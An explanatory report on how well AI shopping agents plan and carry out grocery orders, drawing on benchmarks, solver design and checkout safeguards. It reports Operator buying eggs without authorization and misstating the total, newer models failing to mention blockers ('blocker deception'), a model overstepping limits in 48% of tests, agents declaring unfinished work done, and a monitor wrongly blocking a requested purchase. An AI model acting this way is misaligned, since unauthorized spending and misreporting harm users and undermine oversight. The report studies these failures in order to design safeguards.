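To compare the two coffees, the agent needs their weights as well as their prices. The small pack costs $2.80 per 100 g and the large one $2.40. The division is easy, but an agent that never opens the product details can't do it.

Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested whether agents look up such details. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how eight language models chose between coffee products in a simulated store. The models had to request each piece of information separately. Requests were free in some sessions and cost a simulated $10 each in others. Some goals clearly specified the lowest price per weight, while others were vaguer. The table shows how often, on average, the eight models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price.

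| Goal | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and requests were costly, the models often didn't ask for the package weight or the cents in the price. Stores don't normally list dollars and cents separately, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the full price in one field. The models still sometimes skipped the weight.

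The drop to 29% may have been reasonable, since many people would buy a pack of coffee without reading the label if reading it cost $10. But the same charge had much less effect when the goal was specific, so the wording of the request also influenced what the models looked up.

Real agents don't pay $10 per request, although each request takes some time and computing. The household's instruction to "keep it around $150" is also closer to the vague goal than to the specific one. A store could avoid much of the problem by including the unit price in every search result.

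The pack with the lowest unit price isn't always the best buy. A 500 g bag of salad for $4 is cheaper per gram than a 200 g bag for $2. But if the family eats only 200 g before the rest wilts, the large bag costs twice as much for the same amount of salad. Coffee keeps longer, so the larger pack makes sense if somebody will drink it.

### Mostly right products, often wrong carts

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can plan a whole order. The benchmark, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in January 2026, has 120 shopping tasks and a separate set of travel tasks. In each shopping task, the agent receives a list of products with detailed requirements, and sometimes a budget or coupons. It has 15 tools for jobs such as searching, filtering and managing coupons. Each task has one correct cart, which meets the requirements at the lowest final price.

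The benchmark's match score measures how many of the right products are in the cart, while whole-cart accuracy counts only carts that are entirely correct. The table shows both scores for the seven models that the team tested with and without reasoning, in which a model works through the problem in text before it acts. The figures are four-run averages from Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard of March 2026, after the team had revised several shopping tasks and corrected wrong answers.

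| Model | Match, no reasoning | Match, with reasoning | Whole cart, no reasoning | Whole cart, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59.4 | 88.4 | 13.1 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 38.0 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.0 | 83.7 | 46.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 82.4 | 82.1 | 48.9 | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0 | 78.0 | 31.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 72.3 | 80.6 | 30.1 | 45.6 |
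| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.9 | 73.2 | 10.4 | 35.6 |

Even the best models got nearly four in ten carts wrong. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest whole-cart accuracy, 61.6%, just ahead of GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 56.2% but led the combined ranking because it did far better than the others on travel.

Many carts can contain a mistake even when the match score is high. One example cart from Zhang and colleagues has six items. If GPT-5.2 had an independent 88.4% chance of getting each item right, it would get the whole cart right 48% of the time. Its actual score was higher, probably because its mistakes were concentrated in the harder tasks. For forty items, the same calculation gives less than 1%. But a family would accept many different baskets, so most of those mismatches wouldn't matter.

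Reasoning improved whole-cart accuracy by 5 to 48 percentage points for six of the seven models and slightly reduced it for Qwen 3.5 Plus. GPT-5.2's large gain was measured between no reasoning and its high reasoning setting, so it may not reflect the difference between two ordinary settings.

The tasks have three levels of complexity. At the first level, the agent mostly has to match products to descriptions. The second adds conditions that involve several items, such as a price range, and the third adds coupons. Zhang and colleagues compared three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and found that whole-cart accuracy fell from the first level to the third. This fits the coffee example, where finding coffee is easy but choosing the right pack depends on the rest of the order.

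The researchers also examined 60 failed shopping attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning. They counted 52 errors in global optimization, such as failing to find the combination of products and coupons with the lowest final price. Another 21 errors involved implicit constraints, which the request doesn't state but common sense or the situation implies. Their travel example is trying to book four people on a flight with two seats left. A grocery agent would make a similar mistake if it planned dinner around four salmon fillets when the store had two.

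One attempt can contain several errors, so these counts aren't percentages of failed attempts. The 80 failed travel attempts that the team examined had 101 global errors. The analysis also dates from January, before the corrections, so a few of the failures may have been correct carts that the test marked wrong.

Whole-cart accuracy is also a stricter standard than a parent would apply, because a cart that costs a few cents too much fails just as one missing half its products does. The results therefore measure how often agents find the best possible cart, and agents would find an acceptable one more often.

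Scores for later models are harder to compare. Qwen3.6 Plus ranks first on LLM Stats' *DeepPlanning* page with 41.5%, apparently for travel and shopping combined. The previous version, Qwen 3.5 Plus, scored 37.6% on the DeepPlanning team's own combined ranking. But LLM Stats lists only eight models and leaves out the higher scores that Claude Opus 4.6 (58.9%) and GPT-5.2 (48.2%) got on the team's ranking, so ranking first there doesn't make Qwen3.6 Plus the best planner.

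### Orders with more than one right answer

*ComboShoppingBench*, which the Chinese retailer JD.com published in August 2026, tests newer models. Its 291 tasks include group meals, party supplies and computer parts that have to fit together. For each task, GPT-5.5 first found a basket that worked, then wrote the coupons, budget and request around it, so every task has at least one solution. The benchmark also accepts any other suitable basket.

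To succeed, an agent has to pass four checks. A program recalculates the final price and checks the budget and coupons. A language model judges whether the products suit the request, whether the answer explains the purchase clearly, and whether the prices in it are right. The table shows the results for five of the eleven models.

| Model | Best coupons, no reasoning | Best coupons, with reasoning | Within budget, no reasoning | Within budget, with reasoning | All checks, no reasoning | All checks, with reasoning |
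|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39.2 | 94.2 | 61.9 | 86.3 | 14.4 | 61.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.4 | 91.8 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 30.2 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.4 | 93.8 | 82.8 | 87.3 | 35.7 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.6 | 91.1 | 73.5 | 80.1 | 21.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64.3 | 27.1 | 74.6 | 63.2 | 12.4 | 5.2 |

GPT-5.5's 61.2% is the best result in the test, but it understates how many of the baskets were good, because a poor explanation or a missing price also counts as a failure. The model passed the product check on 83.8% of tasks and the budget and coupon checks on 83.8%, so at least 67.6% of its baskets passed all of these checks. GPT-5.5 also built the tasks, which could have given it an advantage. Stronger models have come out since August, so the best current agents would probably score higher.

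The coupon scores are high partly because the test only checks whether the agent used the best coupons for the basket it chose. The household's $142 order would therefore pass with no discount, even though a different coffee would have made the order cheaper. The DeepPlanning tasks are harder in this respect because the agent has to choose the products and the coupons together.

Coupons that exclude each other caused most of the remaining mistakes. Without reasoning, the agents chose a worse coupon from a group of such coupons in 15% of cases and used none in another 15%. Reasoning reduced these figures to 8% and 7%. The agents rarely missed a coupon that they could add to the others.

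Agents were also much less likely to meet every requirement as the number of requirements grew, even though the failure rate for each one rose only from about 4.8% to 6.6%. An agent with an independent 5% chance of missing each requirement will meet all of them 77% of the time when there are five and 46% of the time when there are fifteen.

Requirements involving several products had the highest failure rate, followed by requirements about quantity. Agents were better at finding suitable products than at making sure the products worked together. An agent shopping for a household could choose five good dinner recipes but buy only enough onions for three.

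### Combining a language model with a solver

An agent doesn't have to do all this planning in text. It can list the household's requirements, look up the products and then pass the calculation to ordinary code or a solver, which can detect clashes and search for the best choice.

With forty items and three versions of each, there are 3⁴⁰ possible baskets, or about 12 quintillion. For the coffee problem, code can find the best one without checking them all. It goes through the list item by item and records every possible subtotal in cents, along with one basket that adds up to it. Two baskets with the same subtotal get the same discount, so the code can discard one of them. If no subtotal goes above $200, there are about 20,000 to keep, and the calculation takes around 2.4 million additions. An ordinary phone can do that in well under a second.

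This shortcut no longer works by itself when products depend on each other, because two baskets with the same subtotal may leave different options open. A general solver can handle such links as extra conditions. For example, if the family wants tortillas only when it also gets beans, the condition is:

tortillas ≤ beans

Both variables are 0 or 1, so the solver can't choose tortillas without beans. Many solvers work by splitting the problem into cases, such as orders with and without the discount. For each case, the solver calculates a price that no basket in that case can go below. If it has already found a cheaper basket elsewhere, it skips the case. Some problems still take a long time, but a weekly grocery order is small for a modern solver.

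The language model still has to turn the family's words into conditions. "Healthier than last week" might become a limit on sugar and a minimum amount of vegetables. If the parent hasn't said what "healthier" means, the solver can't supply the definition. It also can't determine how much more the family would pay for a healthier basket, so the agent has to work out the weights or limits with the family first.

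Some evidence supports dividing the work this way. *Strategic Buying Agents* (Fu and Hu, 2026) studied the decision to buy a product now or wait for a better price. It tested three mathematical rules for when to buy, using almost 49,000 recorded prices for 367 Amazon items. The results suggest that language models do better when they choose a rule and set its inputs than when they decide directly whether to buy or wait. The travel planner in the previous section divides the work similarly, using a solver to find clashing requirements. Neither is direct evidence about grocery baskets, but the arithmetic of a discount is the same for any product.

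A model may not use a calculator even when it has one. All the agents in *ComboShoppingBench* could do calculations by running short pieces of Python code. Qwen3.6-27B did this 1.19 times per task on average with reasoning turned on, compared with 4.21 times with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, it also made more calculation errors and chose the best coupons much less often. The software around the model should therefore calculate the total whenever the cart changes, instead of leaving the model to decide when to do so.

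A solver optimizes only the goals it is given. If the household's agent asks for the lowest price, the solver will return the $133 basket and leave out the extra fruit. The family might prefer the $142 basket with the fruit, because it asked for healthier food and $142 is well within its budget. The solver would also add a large box of chocolate instead of coffee if that were the cheapest way to pass $150.

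Missing constraints are more dangerous. If the language model omits the nut allergy, the solver will choose almond granola whenever that is cheapest. It won't report an error, because the basket correctly solves the problem it received. The agent should write the list of constraints before it looks at prices and check that list against the profile and the parent's answers. It also needs accurate product data, since a solver can't exclude a granola whose ingredients are missing from the store's records.

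### When part of the plan falls through

A good plan can fail when one product sells out. The basket with the large coffee passes the $150 threshold by only $3. If a $4 item is unavailable and the store applies the offer to what it delivers, the subtotal falls to $149 and the household loses the discount. It then pays $149 instead of $133, which is $16 more for one fewer item.

An agent that handles the problem line by line may leave out the missing item as unimportant. If it recalculates the whole order instead, it will find that any substitute costing more than $1 restores the discount. It could also have planned a slightly larger margin from the start, for instance by adding some of the fruit.

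Sometimes the agent has to backtrack, which means undoing earlier choices that depended on the one that failed. If the lasagna sheets sell out, the agent can look for another kind of pasta or use what is already in the cupboard. If nothing suitable is available, it should choose another dinner and reconsider the ricotta and spinach. This is easier if the agent has noted why it chose each item, because otherwise it may not realize that the ricotta was for the lasagna.

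Planning the whole basket again could find a cheaper one, but it could also replace items the parent has already approved. The agent can avoid this by keeping the approved items fixed and letting the solver change only the rest. If no acceptable basket includes all the approved items, the agent needs to ask which one the parent would give up.

*ComboShoppingBench* doesn't test this kind of recovery. The benchmark uses a fixed catalog, so prices and stock never change during a task, and it doesn't simulate limited delivery capacity. An agent could do well on it and still handle a missing item badly when the store has few substitutes left and delivery is hours away.

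## Carrying out many steps and checking before payment

Once the agent has a plan, it still has to find the products, fill the cart, book the delivery and pay. Most of these actions are easy, but the household's order takes about 120 of them, and one bad mistake can spoil the whole order.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting all n steps right is:

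P(no mistakes) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 40 steps without a mistake 67% of the time, and 100 steps 37% of the time. If it also catches and fixes half of its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps leave an error behind, and its chance of finishing 40 steps with no remaining errors rises to 82%.

| Steps with no lasting error | 40 steps | 100 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
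| 99% | 67% | 37% | 30% |
| 99.5% | 82% | 61% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 90% | 89% |

To complete all 120 steps with no uncorrected errors in nine out of ten attempts, the agent could average only about one such error per 1,100 steps. A store can't easily make a model that accurate, but it can add checks that catch mistakes.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

Errors usually come in groups. Suppose the agent misreads something important at the start of one run in ten and then gets 9.1% of the steps in that run wrong, but gets only 0.1% wrong in the other runs. The average error rate is still 1%, but 87% of 40-step runs have no mistakes, compared with 67% if every step had the same 1% chance of error. The runs that start with a misreading average 3.6 mistakes each. If the household's agent loses track of the allergy, for example, it may buy almond granola, hazelnut biscuits and a walnut cake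 in the same order.

Many errors can be fixed before payment. The agent can still remove a wrong item from the cart, so the mistake matters only if it is there at checkout. Two independent checks that each catch half of the mistakes would together catch 75%. If each step has a 1% chance of error, that would raise the chance of a correct 40-step run from about 67% to 90%. But if the same model does both checks and has misunderstood the request, the second check may catch nothing new.

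Some runs show signs of trouble before they fail. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a web agent tries to open a shop's homepage, gets an error page, and then tries the same address twice more. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, can easily detect this repetition. It could stop the agent after three identical failures and make it try another route or skip the item and report the problem.

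### What goes wrong on longer tasks

The example comes from HORIZON, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in April 2026. They started with short tasks that an agent could already do, then made them longer by adding steps or combining several tasks into one. The tasks involved websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robot arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 36.3% of 3,132 recorded attempts, but in only 24.1% of those on websites.

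Success rates fell slowly at first as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came at shorter lengths for website tasks than for operating-system and database tasks. In the robot-arm tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, 41% at the next, then 26% and 7%. If the error rate per step were constant, the second set of tasks would have to be almost twelve times as long as the first to explain the fall from 93% to 41%. The longer tasks must therefore have been harder in some other way, for example because the steps depended on each other.

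Part of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. For websites and operating systems, they kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the score would tend to fall in later runs even if the tasks stayed the same length.

HORIZON sorts failures into seven categories. The household examples are invented.

| Category | What goes wrong | In the household's order |
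|---|---|---|
| Environment | The page changes, or the agent doesn't notice that an action failed | A pop-up blocks the click on tofu, but the agent notes that tofu is in the cart |
| Instruction | The request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it | The agent buys healthier food and overlooks Saturday |
| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact | It assumes that granola without "almond" in its name is free of nuts |
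| Planning error | Steps are missing or in the wrong order | It pays before it has a Thursday slot |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The model's input still contains a requirement, but the agent stops applying it | It reads about the allergy at step 3 and picks almond biscuits at step 90 |
| Memory limitation | The model's input no longer contains the information | A summary of the first 60 steps leaves out the allergy |
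| History error accumulation | Later steps build on an early mistake | It plans dinner for eight and buys double of every ingredient |

Wang and colleagues give a shopping example of catastrophic forgetting. An agent filters the results for new products, spends a long time moving between pages, and then adds a "Renewed" item to the cart. Rereading the requirement just before adding the item might have helped. A larger memory wouldn't have, because the requirement was still in the model's input.

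The case doesn't show how common this failure is. The researchers built some of their detailed examples from patterns reported in other studies, so those examples are more like illustrations than records of real runs. On websites, planning errors made up 74.9% of the failures, environment errors 11.3% and memory limitations 6.2%. The other four categories, including catastrophic forgetting, together made up less than 8%. The large share of planning errors fits DeepPlanning's finding that agents struggle most with the order as a whole.

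A language model assigned these categories. To check them, two experts independently labeled 40 failed trajectories. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed more closely with one human on 40 trajectories, with a kappa of 0.84. This is encouraging, but 40 trajectories are only 2% of the 1,995 failures, and the model may have learned how one person separates the categories. People could often disagree about whether an agent that buys nuts planned badly or forgot the allergy.

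### Whether better models will be enough

Wang and colleagues conclude that better base models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. They argue that different failures need different remedies, and note that the gap between their two models narrowed on very long tasks. But when both models fail almost every time, there is little room for a gap. The study also didn't compare smaller and larger versions of the same model, so it can't show how much a better model would help. It isn't entirely clear which models the study used, because one chart gives the same success rates under the names GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

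Newer models do better on long tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long jobs on a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI also says that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints, whereas GPT-6 Astra adds the new requirement to the existing task. If a parent writes "get some juice too" halfway through a shopping order, the agent should still avoid nuts.

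The harness also makes a large difference. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in two harnesses. ReAct was a minimal loop, while Hermes added tools for planning, memory and running code. On average, the models ended with 53.3% more money in Hermes than in ReAct. Qwen3.7-Max's result nearly tripled, while Kimi K2.6's fell slightly.

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report that the same model can complete longer tasks with a better harness, meaning the software around the model. They consider it an open question how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the harness. Wang and colleagues therefore seem right that the harness matters, but their results don't suggest a limit that better models can't pass.

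### Doing the job every week

An assistant that shops every week also has to keep performing well and learn from earlier orders. MerchantBench tests something similar from the seller's side. Each agent runs a simulated online shop for a year, starting with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can act every 12 simulated hours. The products and demand come from 98,843 real records from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. Refunds and bad reviews arrive only after the customer has received the goods.

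The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, averaged 27.3% of what three people with no experience running an online shop earned. The table shows average final assets in thousands of yuan and the percentage of opportunities in which each agent took any action during its least active 30 days.

| Operator | Assets, ReAct | Assets, Hermes | Least active 30 days, ReAct | Least active 30 days, Hermes |
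|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 59.5 | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 52.9 | 99% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.7 | 42.3 | 53% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 35.6 | 45% | 32% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 11% | 18% |

The people averaged 217,600 yuan and were active at every opportunity. A simple program with fixed rules earned 24,500 yuan, more than 6 of the 16 combinations of model and harness did. Each combination had only three runs, and Qwen3.7-Max's results in Hermes varied widely, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may be luck.

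Some agents gradually stopped working. In ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max acted at 68% of its opportunities in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, then did nothing at 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities. A grocery assistant is unlikely to stop altogether, because a store can start a weekly order automatically, but it could slip into reordering last week's basket without checking whether the family still wants it.

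Agents also differed in how they used delayed feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad outcomes to a product and replaced it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept selling products after refunds. The people removed risky products and looked for similar ones that customers would still want. A household's feedback also arrives late, since a parent who finds slimy spinach on Thursday evening may ask for a refund on Friday, long after the agent has finished. The agent should look up refunds and complaints before the next order and connect each one to the product that caused it.

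Other agents stored a false belief and kept acting on it. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, although demand for each product was independent of the others. It cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Qwen3.7-Max noted on day 282 that the test would end on day 285 and stopped adding products, although 83 days remained. It corrected the mistake only after day 285.

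If a grocery agent noted "store no longer sells oat milk" after finding it out of stock once, it would never search for oat milk again, so it would never find out that the note was wrong. A better note would be "oat milk out of stock on 3 December, check next week".

Running a shop differs from shopping for a family, so the 27.3% isn't an estimate of how well an assistant would buy groceries. Even within retail, the result depends on what the test measures. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another simulated year of running a shop, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models, about 14 times its starting money, but came 16th at avoiding fraud. A high total can hide a serious weakness, just as a cheap, healthy basket can still contain nuts. In MerchantBench, the model also multiplied its starting money by about 14 in ReAct, but it was still far behind the people.

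### Checking each change to the cart

To avoid losing track of a requirement, the agent can keep a short list and reread it before every commitment, such as adding a product, booking a slot or paying. For the household, it might be:

- No tree nuts in any product.
- Enough dinners without meat or fish for the vegetarian adult.
- Delivery on Thursday evening.
- A total of around $150, and never more than $170.
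- No rice or pasta beyond what the recipes need and the cupboard lacks.
- Less sugar than last week, and something nice for Saturday.

The harness should put the list into the model's input each time, because a model that had to open the list itself could forget to. Wang and colleagues recommend memory that brings old constraints back to the model's attention, though they didn't test it. The *RealWorldShop* system kept an explicit record of requirements and got better results, which is indirect evidence that such memory would help.

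After each change, the harness should read the cart back from the store, because the agent's notes may be wrong. If the agent added one pack of tofu, ordinary code can check that exactly one line changed and that the quantity and total are correct. The language model can then compare the ingredients with the list. If the store doesn't provide the ingredients, the agent should treat the product as unsuitable until it finds them.

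Comparing the cart with the store's data works better than asking the model whether it is sure. According to Chen and colleagues, models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. A model that wrongly reports adding the tofu will probably repeat the mistake when asked whether it is sure.

The same check catches duplicates. In another HORIZON example, an agent has to add laundry detergent to a wish list and find the cost of a canceled order. It adds the detergent, confirms it is on the list and finds the order. Then it decides it still needs to add detergent and starts searching again. A shopping list that the harness checks off against the actual cart would have prevented this.

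These checks add little work, since many cart tools already return the new contents after every change. The agent should still do a full check at the end, because some problems involve several products. For example, each of five dinners may look fine on its own even though only one suits the vegetarian adult.

### Rules for substitutes

When a product sells out, the agent has to decide quickly whether to replace it and with what. The right choice depends on what the product is for, so the agent should agree on the rules with the parent beforehand.

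| Product | Acceptable substitute | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Another brand of the same type | Buy a different size |
| Granola | Only one with a full ingredient list and no tree nuts | Leave it out |
| Tofu for a vegetarian dinner | Beans, eggs or another food that adult eats | Change the dinner |
| Saturday cake | Another nut-free dessert at a similar price | Ask the parent |
| A third bag of snacks | None needed | Leave it out |

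A store's software would probably replace tofu with the most similar product or the one that other customers accept. Neither method accounts for who will eat it. A substitution rule that states the item's purpose, such as "protein for the vegetarian adult", excludes chicken.

Replacements that a store worker makes while packing the order are riskier, because they happen after the agent has checked the cart and often after it has paid. If the store allows it, the agent should choose a refund instead of a replacement for any packaged food, unless it has already approved a specific alternative. For milk or bananas, the agent can let the worker choose the replacement. It should also tell the parent which products the store changed, so that someone reads those labels before the child eats anything.

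### Reporting what the agent didn't do

An agent can do most of the work well and still mislead the parent by leaving out what went wrong. One typical failure on long tasks, according to Chen and colleagues, is declaring a half-finished job done. If the agent buys a granola without being able to find its ingredient list and then reports only "Your shopping is done," the parent has no reason to check it.

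The newest models still have this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behavior "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, made such omissions much rarer.

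A grocery agent's instructions should therefore require it to list anything it didn't buy, couldn't check or did differently from the request. The harness can list the unbought items by comparing the shopping list with the final cart. It can also record every failed tool call, which makes it harder for the model to leave one out. The parent doesn't need to hear about a search that failed once and then worked, but does need to know that there was no slot on Thursday evening.

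### The $31 eggs

Several of these failures can combine at checkout, as an early and well-known case shows. In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an agent OpenAI had released the month before. According to OpenAI, Operator used a web browser much as a person does, by looking at screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard.

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), Fowler describes asking the agent, Operator, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services, which gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a store with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card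 app alerted him to a purchase.

Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, more than twice the price it had already found. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43:

| Part of the bill | Amount |
|---|---|
| Eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Priority delivery | $3.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |

It then reported a total of $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees.

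Operator lost track of the goal by choosing eggs that weren't the cheapest, and it bought them without authorization, since Fowler had asked it only to find eggs. OpenAI's launch announcement, which Futurism quotes, said that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. This rule failed because it depended on Operator recognizing when to ask. A payment system that refused any order without Fowler's approval would have stopped the purchase even if Operator had made the same mistakes.

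OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was adding stricter confirmation requirements and improving Operator's ability to detect unclear situations. According to AARP, ChatGPT's later agent mode narrates what it is doing and lets the user interrupt and take over the browser at any time. Neither feature would have helped Fowler much, because he had walked away.

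Stricter safeguards also caused problems. When a writer at Understanding AI sent ChatGPT Agent a photo of a broken smart bulb and asked for a replacement, a security monitor objected that he had never asked to buy one or visit Amazon, although he had asked for both. The monitor had apparently lost track of the request, as Operator had.

Newer models seem better at respecting limits. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, makes sensible assumptions about minor details if the user doesn't reply but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. OpenAI also tested, without the usual safeguards, whether models stay within their limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, the test wasn't about shopping, and even a very low failure rate would produce some unwanted purchases across millions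 of orders.

### What to confirm before paying

Some actions need more care than others because the household can't easily undo them.

| Action | Can the household undo it? | What the agent needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the cart | Yes, until it pays | An automatic check |
| Booking a delivery slot | Usually, but the old slot may be gone | A check of the day, time and address |
| Using a one-time coupon | Not always | A check of the final discount |
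| Paying | Often only until the store starts packing | A parent's approval, or permission given in advance |
| Accepting fresh food at the door | Rarely, except for a refund | A parent's look at anything the store replaced |

The agent should book the delivery slot before it pays, since an order that arrives on Friday could leave the family without dinner on Thursday. Just before payment, it should reread the cart, total and delivery time from the store, because prices and stock may have changed while it was waiting for a reply.

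A confirmation message should put whatever the parent might object to first. Listing forty products in the order the agent found them would bury the important parts. The household's message could be:

"I left out granola because I couldn't find one with a full ingredient list. Tofu was sold out, so Tuesday's curry has chickpeas. The other 38 items are in the cart, including a nut-free lemon cake for Saturday. The total is $148.20 with all fees, and delivery is on Thursday from 6 to 8 p.m. If more items sell out, the store will refund packaged food and may replace fruit, vegetables and milk. Shall I pay?"

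The total has to include every fee and tip. In the eggs case, these came to $18.24, more than the eggs themselves.

### Spending limits and signed instructions

A spending limit protects the household from overspending even if the agent misunderstands everything else. The payment service has to enforce it, because the agent can overlook a limit in its instructions. For an order of "around $150", a limit of $170 leaves room for fruit that weighs more than expected or a more expensive substitute. The agent should still aim for $150.

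A limit on each order doesn't prevent the agent from paying twice. Suppose it clicks the payment button and the page freezes. If it assumes the payment failed and tries again, the family may get two $148 orders, each within the limit. The agent should check the order history before it retries. The store can also give each checkout a unique number and treat a second payment with the same number as a repeat of the first. A weekly limit also helps because it counts both orders together.

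A signed purchase instruction can fix every detail of an order, not only the amount. The parent's phone holds a secret key and uses it to create a digital signature for that order. If the agent later changes a quantity or the address, the signature no longer matches. The store or payment service checks the signature with a public key and rejects the order if the check fails. The agent must never have access to the secret key, or it could approve its own purchases.

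A parent who is available can sign the exact cart. A parent who will be in a meeting can sign conditions in advance, such as "groceries from this store, up to $170, for delivery this Thursday, one order only". Signing conditions is more convenient but gives the agent much more freedom, since $170 worth of the wrong groceries would meet all of them. Neither method ensures that the order is sensible, because a signature proves only that the parent approved it, and a parent can approve almond granola without noticing the almonds.

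### Why people approve without reading

If the agent asked the parent to approve each of the forty items and each approval took 15 seconds, the approvals alone would take ten minutes. Nearly all of the requests would be fine, so the parent would soon learn that tapping "yes" without reading almost always works. They could then easily miss the one request that mattered, for a granola with almonds, because it would look just like the other 39.

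Evidence from other settings suggests that people relax their checks. Experienced Claude Code users were more willing to skip step-by-step approval, though they also interrupted the agent more often. People who had answered an assistant's questions often accepted its faulty recommendations.

The agent should therefore ask the parent only about decisions that are expensive, hard to undo or outside what the parent has already allowed. Automatic checks can handle the rest. This usually means one approval just before payment, and another if the store later proposes a substitution that the rules don't cover. After a few months of good orders, the parent might let the agent pay for ordinary weekly orders without asking, up to the limit. It should still ask when an order is unusual, for example when it includes a new packaged food whose ingredients nobody has checked.

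## Judging whether an assistant shops well

Before letting an agent pay for the weekly shop by itself, a parent needs to know how often it gets the order right, but a single score won't tell them much.

### What a fair test measures

If a family has a nut allergy and the agent buys 39 suitable items and a box of almond granola, it has chosen 97.5% of the items correctly, but the order has failed. Tests that accept only perfect baskets are too strict. DeepPlanning, for instance, fails a cart that costs a few cents too much. It's better to record both how many items the family would keep and whether the whole basket works as a week's food.

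A test should report violations of hard constraints separately because an average score hides them. Suppose a household must avoid tree nuts, and a test deducts 5 points out of 100 for each mistake in an order. Over ten orders, an agent that buys one product with tree nuts and makes no other mistake averages 99.5 points. An agent that buys the wrong brand of milk in every order averages 95, but the household should prefer that agent.

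The test should also count the shopper's time. If a parent used to spend 40 minutes on the order and now spends 5 minutes answering questions and 15 checking the cart, the assistant saves 20 minutes. The cost is the final bill with all fees, plus whatever the assistant costs.

Yang and colleagues point out that earlier shopping tests reveal little about whether an agent can revise an assumption or recover when the shopper rejects a product. To test this, the tester has to reject at least one product the agent suggests.

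Some failures are the store's fault. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) kept the shopping task the same and compared merchants instead of agents. About one in five of 555 websites didn't let an agent that identified itself read the home page. All four merchants that the study examined in depth left the total price or a refund condition unclear. A tester should record these failures separately, since an agent can't include a delivery fee that the store doesn't show.

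### Getting it right once or every week

Suppose an agent gets the order right 60% of the time, and one week's result doesn't affect the next. Over four weeks:

chance of at least one correct order = 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97%

chance of four correct orders = 0.6⁴ = 13%

The 97% matters to a programmer who can run an agent four times and keep the best result, but the 13% matters more to a family, who need the order to be right every week.

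| Chance of a correct order | At least one correct in 4 weeks | All 4 weeks correct | All 52 weeks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 13% | Almost 0% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 0.4% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 81% | 7% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 96% | 59% |

In real use, an agent's errors from week to week aren't independent. An agent that handles exclusions badly may make the same mistake every week. One that has learned the family's usual order may do well for months, then fail when guests come to stay. A test should therefore repeat some orders exactly and vary others.

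### Visa's test of 22 agents

In November 2026, Visa (2026) published results for 22 AI models from 12 labs on 15 shopping scenarios. Roberts (2026) reports in Fortune's *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that the agents had to buy a TV, a laptop or a hair appliance. Another AI agent played the shopper and volunteered only some of the needs on its list.

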